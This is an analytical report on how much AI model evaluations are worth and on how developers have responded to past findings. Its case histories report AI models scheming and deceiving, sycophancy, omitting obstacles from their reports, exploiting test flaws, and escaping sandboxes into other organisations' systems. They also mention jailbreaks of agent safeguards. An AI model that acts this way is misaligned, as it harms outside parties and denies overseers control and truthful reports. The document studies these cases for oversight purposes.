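Retirement is also an imperfect measure of how long a finding matters. Many customers move to a newer model before the old one is retired, and Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet only eight months after its release. If the finding mattered for only eight months, the evaluation in the example would be worth 10.2. Evidence about a deployed agent can become outdated even sooner if the developer changes the agent's tools or safeguards. But a finding may also apply to the next model, just as evidence about a drug stays useful when that drug becomes the standard that later drugs compete against.

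The same list gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer routinely removes a model. Anthropic gave customers about two months' notice before retiring the two Haiku models and nearly four months' before retiring Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company can act faster in an emergency, but if it responded to a flag on the schedule of a routine retirement, the three-month delay in the running example would be about right.

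### The cost of waiting for the result

The surest way to avoid a late response is to finish the evaluation before release, but that also takes time. Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, consider a new treatment that looks better than the old one but might not be. The health service can adopt it without more evidence, adopt it and run a trial at the same time, or delay the decision until trial results are available. Delay denies patients a treatment that is probably better. Adopting first avoids this, but the health service may then bear the cost of reversing the decision if the trial goes badly.

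Their follow-up, *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008), shows that the value of keeping the decision open while a study runs is the study's EVSI. When adoption is irreversible, delaying it to run a trial is better than adopting without one if the EVSI exceeds the trial's expected costs, including the benefit that patients miss during the delay. When adoption is reversible, adopting and testing together may be best. Reversal costs make that strategy less attractive because they shrink the gain from reversing, so fewer of the possible results would justify it.

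In the running example, suppose that the evaluation takes one month, about the longest access that the voluntary American framework asks for. Suppose also that the model will retire 12 months from now, regardless of when the developer releases it. Each month of waiting then reduces the evaluation's value by 5.75. Of this, 2.5 is the expected net benefit of deploying for a month on present evidence, and 3.25 is lost because the result guides one month less of service. After its fee, the evaluation is worth 19 with no wait and 13.25 with a month's wait. If the wait were longer than about 3.3 months, the developer would do better to release the model untested.

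The alternative is to release now and test during the first month. A released model is easier to test than a widely available drug, because nobody has to recruit patients who are willing to go without the drug. The table compares total expected net benefit under three assumptions about what happens after release. In all three cases, a developer that waits for the result withholds a flagged model entirely.

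| Strategy | Even harm, full withdrawal | Even harm, slow and partial response | Half of harm in first month, full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Release and test | 45.8 | 22.7 | 25.8 |
| Wait one month for the test | 43.3 | 43.3 | 42.8 |

Releasing and testing together is best only in the first column, where the developer withdraws a flagged model immediately and completely, and little harm has happened by then. Its advantage over waiting is 2.5. A flag has probability 0.17, so a withdrawal that cost more than about 15, perhaps because customers had built products on the model, would outweigh that advantage. In the other two columns, testing after release is worse than not testing, because the result comes too late to justify the fee. A developer that is slow to restrict released models therefore has a strong reason to finish testing before release.

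The loss from waiting depends heavily on the fixed retirement date. Anthropic says on its *Model deprecations* page that it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, which suggests that the arrival of successors determines when a model is retired. If a month's delay at the start instead added a month of service at the end, the benefit would only be postponed, and the loss would be much smaller.

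The same question determines the result of a drug example in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025). An imaginary new drug cures 65% of patients and the existing treatment 55%, and each cure brings ten years of good health. There are 500 patients a year, and another trial would take two years to report. Krebs and colleagues calculate that patients would lose 127 healthy years by waiting for the trial and that the better evidence would save about 435, so the regulator should wait. But the 127 years include only the health that patients lose during those two years, which assumes that everyone can still have the drug afterwards with no lasting damage. If the 900 patients left on the old treatment never get the new drug, each loses about 0.88 years after discounting. The delay then loses them nearly 800 healthy years in total, and the regulator should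 approve the drug at once.

### A quick test or a thorough one

Because information loses value when it is delayed, the most accurate evaluation may not be the best one to buy. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for chemicals in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*. They define the cost of delay as what a test's information would be worth immediately, minus what it is worth when it arrives. The delay includes the time needed to run the test, make a decision and put controls in place.

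In their main example, 350 million people are exposed to a made-up chemical. A regulator will restrict it only when confident that the risk is above a target. A quick test takes one year and costs $5,000, and a thorough one takes five years and costs $5 million. New controls take another two years, and the analysis covers 20 years in all.

| | Value if immediate | Cost of delay | Value when it arrives |
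|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | $31.4bn | $2.6bn | $28.9bn |
| Thorough test | $36.7bn | $13.6bn | $23.1bn |

The thorough test gives better information, but when the regulator starts out knowing very little about the chemical, the harm from four more years of exposure outweighs the value of the extra accuracy. When Hagiwara and colleagues assumed some earlier knowledge of the chemical's toxicity, or added uncertainty about exposure that neither test could reduce, the thorough test had the higher value despite the delay. In those cases, the quick test was better only on return per dollar, because it cost a thousandth as much.

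EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* applies the framework to a real choice. The US Environmental Protection Agency has developed an assessment that is based on a five-day animal study and takes less than a year in total. The traditional process relies on a two-year rodent study and can take several years. The agency preferred the quicker assessment in most of the scenarios it considered. It was judging its own product with a framework its scientists had helped to write. However, the reason it gives, the health benefit of an earlier decision, also drives the result in the made-up example.

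AI evaluators face a similar choice between an automated test and months of expert probing. Suppose the evaluation in the running example takes a month, and a more thorough one at the same price flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If both gave results immediately, the thorough one would be worth 52.5 and the original 39. When the model's retirement date is fixed and a flag leads to a complete hold, the thorough one is the better choice only if it takes less than about 2.8 months.

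## When one party pays for the evaluation and another decides

The comparison of a quick test with a thorough one assumed that the developer holds the release completely after a flag. A developer that pays for its own evaluation can at least decide in advance to do this. A government institute or a charitable funder can choose the test and pay for it, but the developer still decides on the release. Either one therefore has to predict what the developer will do after a flag and after a pass, and a wrong prediction can mislead it as badly as a wrong estimate of the test's accuracy.

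### Treating later acts as uncertain events

In the 1970s, Decisions and Designs, a consulting firm in Virginia, tried to value the systems that collected intelligence on Soviet weapons, but its clients did not control how the United States would respond to the findings. Kelly, Peterson and colleagues (1974), in *Decision Theory Research*, therefore treated the response as an uncertain event and gave each possible decision a probability. They included cases where officials did not believe an accurate warning, received it too late for countermeasures, or believed it but accepted the risk for political or budgetary reasons. They also included false warnings that led to wasted spending.

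One of their examples was a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Intelligence analysts estimated a 15% chance of a major development effort in the coming year, and an 80% chance that such an effort would succeed. They gave an 85% chance that American intelligence would detect the missile and convince the decision-makers. With further estimates of how officials would react, the expected cost to the United States came to about $160 million over four or five years. Without one particular sensor, it rose to about $200 million, so the sensor was worth about $40 million for this problem, after allowing for officials who respond badly to good warnings.

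Rex Brown, who worked on the study, argued in *Heresy in Decision Analysis* (1978) against treating the later act as certain. His argument applies even when the same person buys a study and acts on it. By the time they act, that person may know things that the model leaves out, so the study's result alone does not determine what they will do. Brown (1978), in *Research on Decision-Analytic Technology*, argues that attempts at preposterior modelling often fail for this reason. An analyst can assign probabilities to the later acts, or leave those acts out of the model and judge the probabilities of the final outcomes directly. A consistent person who conditions properly gets the same expected utility from every version of the model.

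In the running example, at a prior of 1%, the evaluation is worthless on its own because a flag raises the probability of danger only to 7.5%, which is too low to justify a hold. Now suppose that somebody else will also report the results of an equally accurate, independent test before release. Two flags would raise the probability to 39%, which is enough to justify a hold, so the first evaluation now adds 2.85. An analyst who left the other test out of the model would wrongly value the evaluation at zero. Kelly and Peterson (1975), in *Decision Theory Research*, note that the standard assumption typically undervalues the search for information.

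The analyst could instead treat the hold as an event. After one flag, the chance that the developer will hold is about 15%. Combining that figure with the 7.5% probability of danger would wrongly give the evaluation a value of −0.8. The developer holds only when the other test has also flagged the model, so 39% of the models it holds are dangerous. A response function that depends only on the evaluation's result, such as Heath's m(X), leaves out this link between the developer's private knowledge and the truth. An institute should expect the developer to have some private knowledge, since developers usually know their own models better than outsiders do.

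Forecasts of other people's decisions may be poor. Kelly and colleagues expected their method to be inaccurate wherever it relied on broad intuitive judgement, though they thought it might still do better than an explicit model when nobody could foresee the later events and decisions. Their analysts agreed more easily about what Soviet engineers could do than about what Soviet leaders intended, and a developer's response to a flag depends on what the developer intends. The consultants supplied many of the estimates of American reactions from their years of experience with the Department of Defense. They suggested refining the estimates by looking at past decisions or asking the staff who made them.

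Treating the developer's response as a chance event can also make it look fixed. An institute that assigns a 40% probability to a hold may forget that it could ask the developer for a commitment before paying for the test. The analysis should value testing with and without a commitment as separate options.

### A response derived from incentives

A developer's payoffs offer one way to forecast its response. Suppose that it counts the whole gain from releasing a safe model but only a fraction f of the harm from releasing a dangerous one, because most of that harm falls on other people. After a flag, deployment brings the developer an expected 9 from safe models and costs it 48f from dangerous ones. It therefore holds when

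48f > 9, or f > 18.75%.

Below the threshold, the developer releases every flagged model, so the evaluation has no value to society through this decision. Above the threshold, the developer holds every flagged model, and the evaluation is worth the full 39.

| Share of harm the developer counts | After a flag | Value to the developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Deploys | 0 | 0 |
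| 30% | Holds | 5.4 | 39 |
| 70% | Holds | 24.6 | 39 |
| 100% | Holds | 39 | 39 |

The developer's own gain from the evaluation is 48f − 9, so it would pay the price of 20 only if f were above about 60%. Between 18.75% and 60%, the developer would act on the evaluation but would not buy it. An institute that pays in those cases secures a gain of 39 that society would otherwise miss. The institute will rarely know f, however, and if it can only estimate the chance that f is above 18.75%, that chance must be at least 51% for the evaluation to be worth its cost.

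A more accurate evaluation has a lower threshold, because its flags are more convincing. In the example, the threshold is 1.5 times the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% lowers it to 3.75%. A perfect evaluation would persuade any developer that cared about the harm at all.

That last result assumes that a developer earns nothing from a dangerous model, but customers may pay for dangerous models too. Suppose that every release earns the developer 100 and that a dangerous one does 700 of harm, so society's net loss is still 600. The threshold for the original evaluation rises to about 30%. A developer that counts less than a seventh of the harm (about 14%) will now release a model that it knows to be dangerous, so no evaluation, however accurate, can add value by changing its decision.

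A hold may also cost the developer less than the example assumes. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, and the company said that no incident had prompted the delay, so a hold that follows a published warning might lower the share price instead. Still, an institute should not assume that investors will always react badly to a hold.

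### How a finding can make the decision worse

Good's theorem that free information cannot hurt applies to a decision-maker who responds well, and an institute cannot assume that a developer will. Suppose that the developer would release the model to half of its customers without an evaluation. After a pass it changes nothing, but after a flag it raises access to 60%. The evaluation's value is then

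−39 × 0.6 + 69 × 0.5 − 15 = −3.9,

before subtracting its cost. The developer has widened access only in the cases where wider access does expected harm.

A finding about a model's capabilities might provoke such a response. If an evaluation shows that a model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, security companies and attackers also learn that the model is worth having. A developer that had planned a cautious release might then give more paying customers access. Rivals might also conclude that the ability is within reach and try to match it. The calculation above leaves out this harm.

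A pass can do harm when the developer treats a narrow test as evidence that the model is safe in general. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous because it helps hackers and a separate 20% chance of being dangerous in some other way. Deployment stops being worthwhile when the probability of danger reaches 14%, so at 25% in total the developer is right to hold. An evaluation that looks only for hacking ability flags 80% of models with that danger and 10% of all others. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous in either way is still 22%, so the developer should still hold. If it deploys instead, the evaluation's value is −46.5.

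Developers can also overreact. At a prior of 1%, deploying is the better choice even after a flag. A developer that held every flagged model would avoid an expected loss of 4.8 but give up an expected benefit of 9.9, so the evaluation would have a value of −5.1. A rule that requires a hold after every flag would therefore make this evaluation less valuable for low-risk models.

An institute has some control over these responses. It can state which dangers a pass does not cover, and it can give the details of an alarming ability to the developer without publishing them. If it keeps a flag secret, though, customers and regulators cannot respond to it.

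### When the developer chooses the test

Developers also run their own evaluations, and may choose them with the readers of the results in mind. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) describes the general case, in which a producer decides which tests to perform and which statistics to report to consumers. Economists study such choices under the name *Bayesian persuasion*, following a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes their model, in which a sender controls what information a receiver gets, and the receiver updates their beliefs correctly and then acts in their own interest. The receiver also knows how the sender's test works, as *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) explains. The sender can influence the receiver only by choosing how much the test reveals.

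*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) uses the example of an adviser who wants a company to hire students. Each student is excellent with probability 1/3 and otherwise weak. The company hires anyone who is at least as likely to be excellent as weak. If the adviser recommends only excellent students, a third of students get jobs. If the adviser also recommends half of the weak ones, a recommended student is excellent with probability one half. The company then hires every recommended student, so two thirds of all students get jobs. The company knows the adviser's policy, but it cannot do better by ignoring the recommendations.

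A developer could do the same to a regulator that can block a release. Suppose the model is dangerous with probability 0.5, the regulator uses society's payoffs from the running example, and the developer wants to release the model whether or not it is dangerous. Without a test, the regulator blocks the model. With a perfect test, it allows the release half the time. The developer does better with a test that passes every safe model and one sixth of the dangerous ones. A model that passes this test has a 1 in 7 probability of being dangerous, the highest the regulator will accept, and the chance of release rises to 58%.

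The developer's test is worth nothing to the regulator, even though it catches 83% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, making it better on both counts than the evaluation in the running example. This is because the expected gain from releasing safe models exactly equals the expected loss from releasing the dangerous models the test misses. A perfect test would be worth 50 to the regulator. A test that caught 90% of dangerous models would be worth 20, but it would cut the chance of release to 55%, so the developer has a reason to stop improving its test at 83%.

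The sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model must meet the condition that Skyrms's graph illustrated: the posteriors must average out to the prior. Here the developer splits a prior of 50% into posteriors of 14% and 100%. If the prior were 10%, the regulator would allow the release without a test, and the developer would do best to avoid any test that could change the regulator's mind.

The model also assumes that the sender reports every result. A developer that can keep results private could instead repeat a test until its AI model passes, then report only the pass. Suppose the prior is 10% again and the regulator blocks any AI model without a reported pass. If each run's errors are independent, two attempts lower the evaluation's value only from 39 to 37.5, because removing most false alarms nearly offsets the harm from approving dangerous models more often. Five attempts lower it to 19.7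 and ten to 6.4. Repeated runs will probably share some errors, which would slow the decline.

A regulator that knows about the attempts can ask for all the results, or treat a missing result as a warning sign. Gaps in the public reporting of AI evaluations make this difficult. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second report to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Of the results grouped by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. Developers' own reports omitted these settings most often. These figures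 cover benchmarks of all kinds, many unrelated to safety. Missing details do not prove that anyone concealed a bad result, but they make concealment hard to detect.

### Promises in company safety frameworks

A developer can state in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

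A public promise not to release flagged models can change the developer's response by giving it something to lose, such as trust, if it breaks the promise. In the example, a developer that counts 10% of the harm gains an expected 4.2 by releasing the models that the evaluation flags. A flag has probability 0.17, so the gain is about 25 per flagged model, and the developer would keep the promise only if breaking it led to a loss of at least that size each time.

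Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment but kept existing safeguards in place. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone. Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months, explaining how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying its models. The company therefore now promises more disclosure but a less definite response.

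Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The running example gives this argument some support. Suppose that if a flagged model were held, a rival's model would replace half of its harm and half of its benefit. The hold would then be worth half as much to society, but the developer would still lose all of its own gain, so it would hold only if it counted at least 37.5% of the harm. But the argument also favours Anthropic's commercial interest, so an institute should estimate for itself how much of the harm a rival would replace.

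Another of Anthropic's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. A strict promise can therefore improve a developer's response to each flag it accepts while reducing the number it accepts. Explaining away half of the flags halves the evaluation's value, just as ignoring half of them would.

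The old commitment was also weaker than many readers thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, but they still believe that dropping the commitment makes the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely. On balance, they would rather the company be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless.

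An institute that commissions six months of testing cannot assume that the framework in force at the start will still apply when the results arrive. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions of its framework between version 3.0 in February and July 8, 2026.

### Contracts, liability and law

Before testing begins, an evaluator can ask for a contract that sets which version of the model it will test, whether every run counts, and whether it may publish. Those terms protect against selective disclosure, but only a term about the release itself obliges the developer to act on the findings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Such access can help outsiders find a danger, but it does not by itself let them stop a release.

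Liability increases the share of the harm that a developer expects to bear, though it compels neither a hold nor disclosure. If a developer counts 10% of the harm and the prospect of lawsuits adds another 10%, the total of 20% passes the 18.75% threshold and the evaluation's value rises from zero to 39. This effect is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a dangerous release would do harm worth ten times the company's assets, liability alone cannot make the developer count more than 10% of the harm. Liability may also discourage testing, since a court could later treat a recorded flag as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

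*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the laws that three American states have passed on large AI developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the audits that Illinois requires. The Next Web (2026) describes the European Commission's new powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

| Law | Applies from | Main provisions | What it compels |
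|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Disclosure, and a hold only if the developer's own framework requires one |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and outside checks |
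| European Union, AI Act | August 2026 for these powers | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A hold, if the Commission orders one |

California comes closest of the three states to enforcing a response, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. But the developer writes that framework and can revise it, so the law gives it a reason to promise little. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework, so a promise in its voluntary policy does not automatically become enforceable. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developers the law covers, which have revenue of $500 million.

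The Commission's powers differ because they can lead to a hold even if the developer counts none of the harm. An institute that expects the Commission to act on a flag must forecast the Commission's judgement and speed as well as the developer's. A European order also does not affect sales elsewhere. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the planned deployment, and harm and benefit were proportional to deployment, a complete European hold after a flag would secure only 7.8 of the evaluation's value of 39.

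## What AI developers have done with evaluation findings

Developers' responses to earlier findings are more direct evidence of how they will respond to a flag than incentives or laws are. To estimate a response function from these cases, an analyst needs to know what the evaluator found, when the developer learned of it, what the developer changed, how long the change took, and how much of the problem it removed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many of these details for about a dozen findings from 2025 and 2026. Most appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model about its tests and safeguards, or in accounts written after something went wrong.

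### Flaws that a developer can patch

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Britain's AI Security Institute had been attacking the agent's safeguards against biological misuse since May. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the institute found seven universal attacks, each a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI patched all seven over four rounds of testing and repair. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week, and the institute had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports by August. Some of these reports led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain the classifiers that screen conversations.

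OpenAI also asked 16 people with relevant doctorates to attack the agent. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either patched each of these 16 submissions or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The system card reports these two outcomes together, so a reader cannot tell how many of the submissions led to a patch. Some may have been false alarms, and OpenAI may have dismissed others that were real risks.

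Government testers kept testing the agent after its launch. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

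Security companies report similar speeds. Zenity reported a flaw to OpenAI on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8, according to SecurityWeek. Aurascape, another security company, reported a flaw on August 4, 2025, and says that OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. Such repairs rarely end the problem, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company keeps using automated attacks to search for new flaws in its browser agent.

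These responses were quick and nearly complete, but a patch costs the developer much less than keeping a model off the market. In the running example, suppose a patch makes every flagged dangerous model safe and leaves the flagged safe ones unchanged. The evaluation is then worth 0.08 × 700 = 56, compared with 39 if the developer withholds flagged models. The developer avoids the expected loss of 48 in both cases, but with a patch it also keeps the 9 from flagged safe models and gains 8 from the repaired ones.

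For the same reason, a record of quick patches is weak evidence of whether a developer would withhold a release. In the earlier incentive model, only developers that count more than 18.75% of the harm in their decisions withhold a flagged model, but a developer that counted just 1% would still apply a free patch.

### Unwanted behaviour

An unwanted tendency is harder to fix, because the developer may have to retrain the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, assessed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it tended to scheme and deceive (Wiggers, 2025, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version*). Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and disclosed the advice in the accompanying *System Card* (2025), which also contained the company's first detailed assessment of a model's alignment.

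Customers did not receive the version that Apollo tested, but that may not count as a hold on its release. Developers routinely revise early versions, so Anthropic might never have released that one even if Apollo had found nothing. The effect of Apollo's advice depends on how the final model would have differed without it, which outsiders cannot observe.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated evaluations looked good before launch and that a small group of users liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it. The company launched the update anyway and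 later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so many people were exposed even in five days.

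OpenAI did not scale back the launch at all in response to testers' doubts, but users' evidence of the same problem led to a complete withdrawal within about two days. This fits a response function with a threshold, like the one Willan and Eckermann proposed for doctors. It also fits a developer that responds mainly to public complaints, and one case is not enough to tell the two apart.

The withdrawal still came early in the update's expected life. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. Five days is about 7% of that period, so if the harm were spread evenly, the withdrawal would have prevented about 93% of the harm that a hold before launch would have prevented. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the only evidence was qualitative and user tests looked good.

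Developers have since released other models with known faults. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. An outside tester had also seen it exploit a flaw in a test environment to read files it was not meant to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low-severity. In its November 2026 launch post for GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. By launch, OpenAI had added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions, but the change applied only to that product.

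A developer that releases a model with a known fault has not necessarily ignored the finding. In the running example, deployment is the better option until the probability of danger reaches about 14%, so releasing after a mild warning can be correct. The published accounts rarely include the developer's estimate of the probability of serious harm, and without it an outsider cannot tell whether the developer responded too weakly or made a reasonable judgement.

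### A model withheld for its abilities

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of concerns about hacking, the clearest recent case of a developer withholding a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated April 7, describes the model as the company's most capable so far. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that it could have given attackers previously unknown ways into most of the world's software. By his count, it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely.

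About two months later, in June 2026, Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Anthropic therefore responded to the finding by first withholding general release completely and then releasing with restrictions, although an impressive result can also tempt a developer to widen access. It is uncertain how much of the two-month wait was due to the finding, since Anthropic might have waited for some of that time anyway.

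### Sandbox escapes

Anthropic took longer to respond to a different problem. Developers often confine AI agents to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from outside data and the internet. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI says its security team noticed the activity, but Hugging Face had already stopped it and begun an investigation by the time the two companies spoke.

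The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reports three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Sophos, a security company, dates the earliest to April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August because its first search had missed some records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious.

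The evidence had therefore existed for about three months in one case and seven in another before anyone at Anthropic recognised it. Preposterior analysis counts time from when the decision-maker sees the result. When an evaluation produces more records than people can read, the analysis also has to include the delay before anyone notices a finding, in addition to the delay in acting on it.

In August the AI Security Institute reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did for such tests, and has since changed that practice. The institute acted faster in a July incident involving OpenAI models, containing the activity within about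 an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI.

Anthropic changed its testing within a month of its first disclosure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes better containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators. InfoQ (2026) reports that METR would also help audit the test environments. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to its models' tendency to reason towards conclusions they already favoured and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its system cards had described both before it knew about the incidents, but it announced these changes only afterwards.

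Changing the models' behaviour took longer than changing the sandboxes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weak sandbox, with something useful outside it. The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that the test covers 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

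*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the improvement when Mythos 5.2 came out in November. Help Net Security's account of the same release gives a different measure, the share of scenarios in which the model used any credentials or files from outside, which fell 92%, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The measure of misuse fell by 94% to 98%. The newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

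Anthropic is not sure what caused the improvement, though training the models to respect boundaries may have helped. Some of the improvement would probably have come with newer models anyway, and some could be due to models recognising the test. The full reduction is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of responding to the finding.

Simpler measures than training a new model also worked well in the tests. Telling a model what kind of sandbox it was in, what it could access, and when to stop and report a problem cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. Combining such instructions with automatic checks on the model's actions and a tool for reporting flaws reduced misuse by Mythos 5 to 0.1%. In the tests, these changes to an existing model's setup achieved at least as much as the improvement that did not arrive in a new model until November.

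### The cases together

The table lists the main cases. "Lag" means the time from the developer learning of the problem to the response.

| Finding | Who found it | When the developer knew | Response | How complete | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent: seven ways past biological safeguards | AI Security Institute | May to July 2025 | Patches | All seven | Fixed before launch |
| ChatGPT agent: two security flaws | CAISI | July 2025 | Patches | Both | One business day |
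| ChatGPT: agent flaw | Zenity | June 2026 | Patch | Fixed | Four days |
| ChatGPT: flaw in a user's session | Aurascape | August 2025 | Patch | Fixed | Up to two weeks |
| Early Claude Opus 4: scheming and deception | Apollo Research | Before May 2025 release | Release of a later version | Unclear | Before launch |
| GPT-4o update: behaviour "slightly off" | OpenAI's testers | Before April 24, 2025 | Full launch | None | No response |
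| GPT-4o update: sycophancy | OpenAI, from user feedback | April 27, 2025 | New instructions, then withdrawal | Complete | About two days |
| Mythos Preview: hacking ability | Anthropic | By April 7, 2026 | No general release; safeguards on the next model | Complete for two months, then partial | Before launch |
| Claude models: unauthorised access during tests | Anthropic and AI Security Institute | July to August 2026 | Better containment, then a new model | Misuse in tests down 94–98% | One month for containment, 15 weeks for the model |
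| Mythos 5.1: less honest under pressure | Anthropic | By September 1, 2026 | Release with disclosure | No hold | No hold |
| GPT-6.2: failure to mention obstacles | OpenAI | By November 2026 | Added instructions | Partial, in one product | Ready at launch |

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. The table does not include this delay because the company did not link it to a particular incident. The delay may well have followed test results, but nobody outside the company can match it to a finding.

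### One agent followed for five months

Case histories seldom show how many findings led to no change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, came closer to a count by comparing one company's evaluations with its record of software changes. The company, micro1, recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Its agent, Zara, interviews job candidates by video and conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study.

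Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They checked nine areas, including delays, interruptions, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. They also marked critical failures, nearly three quarters of which were mismatches between sound and picture. In those five months, the company made three production changes that affected the agent's behaviour, on April 12, July 16 and July 29.

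Zhang and Esposito begin by modeling why such evaluations might be worth paying for. Their first proposition is that an evaluation has no value unless repairs depend on its findings. If the company cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, its losses are the same with or without the evaluation, no matter how many interviews the evaluation scores. In this case, the covariance between findings and response is zero, and the evaluation causes no general shift either.

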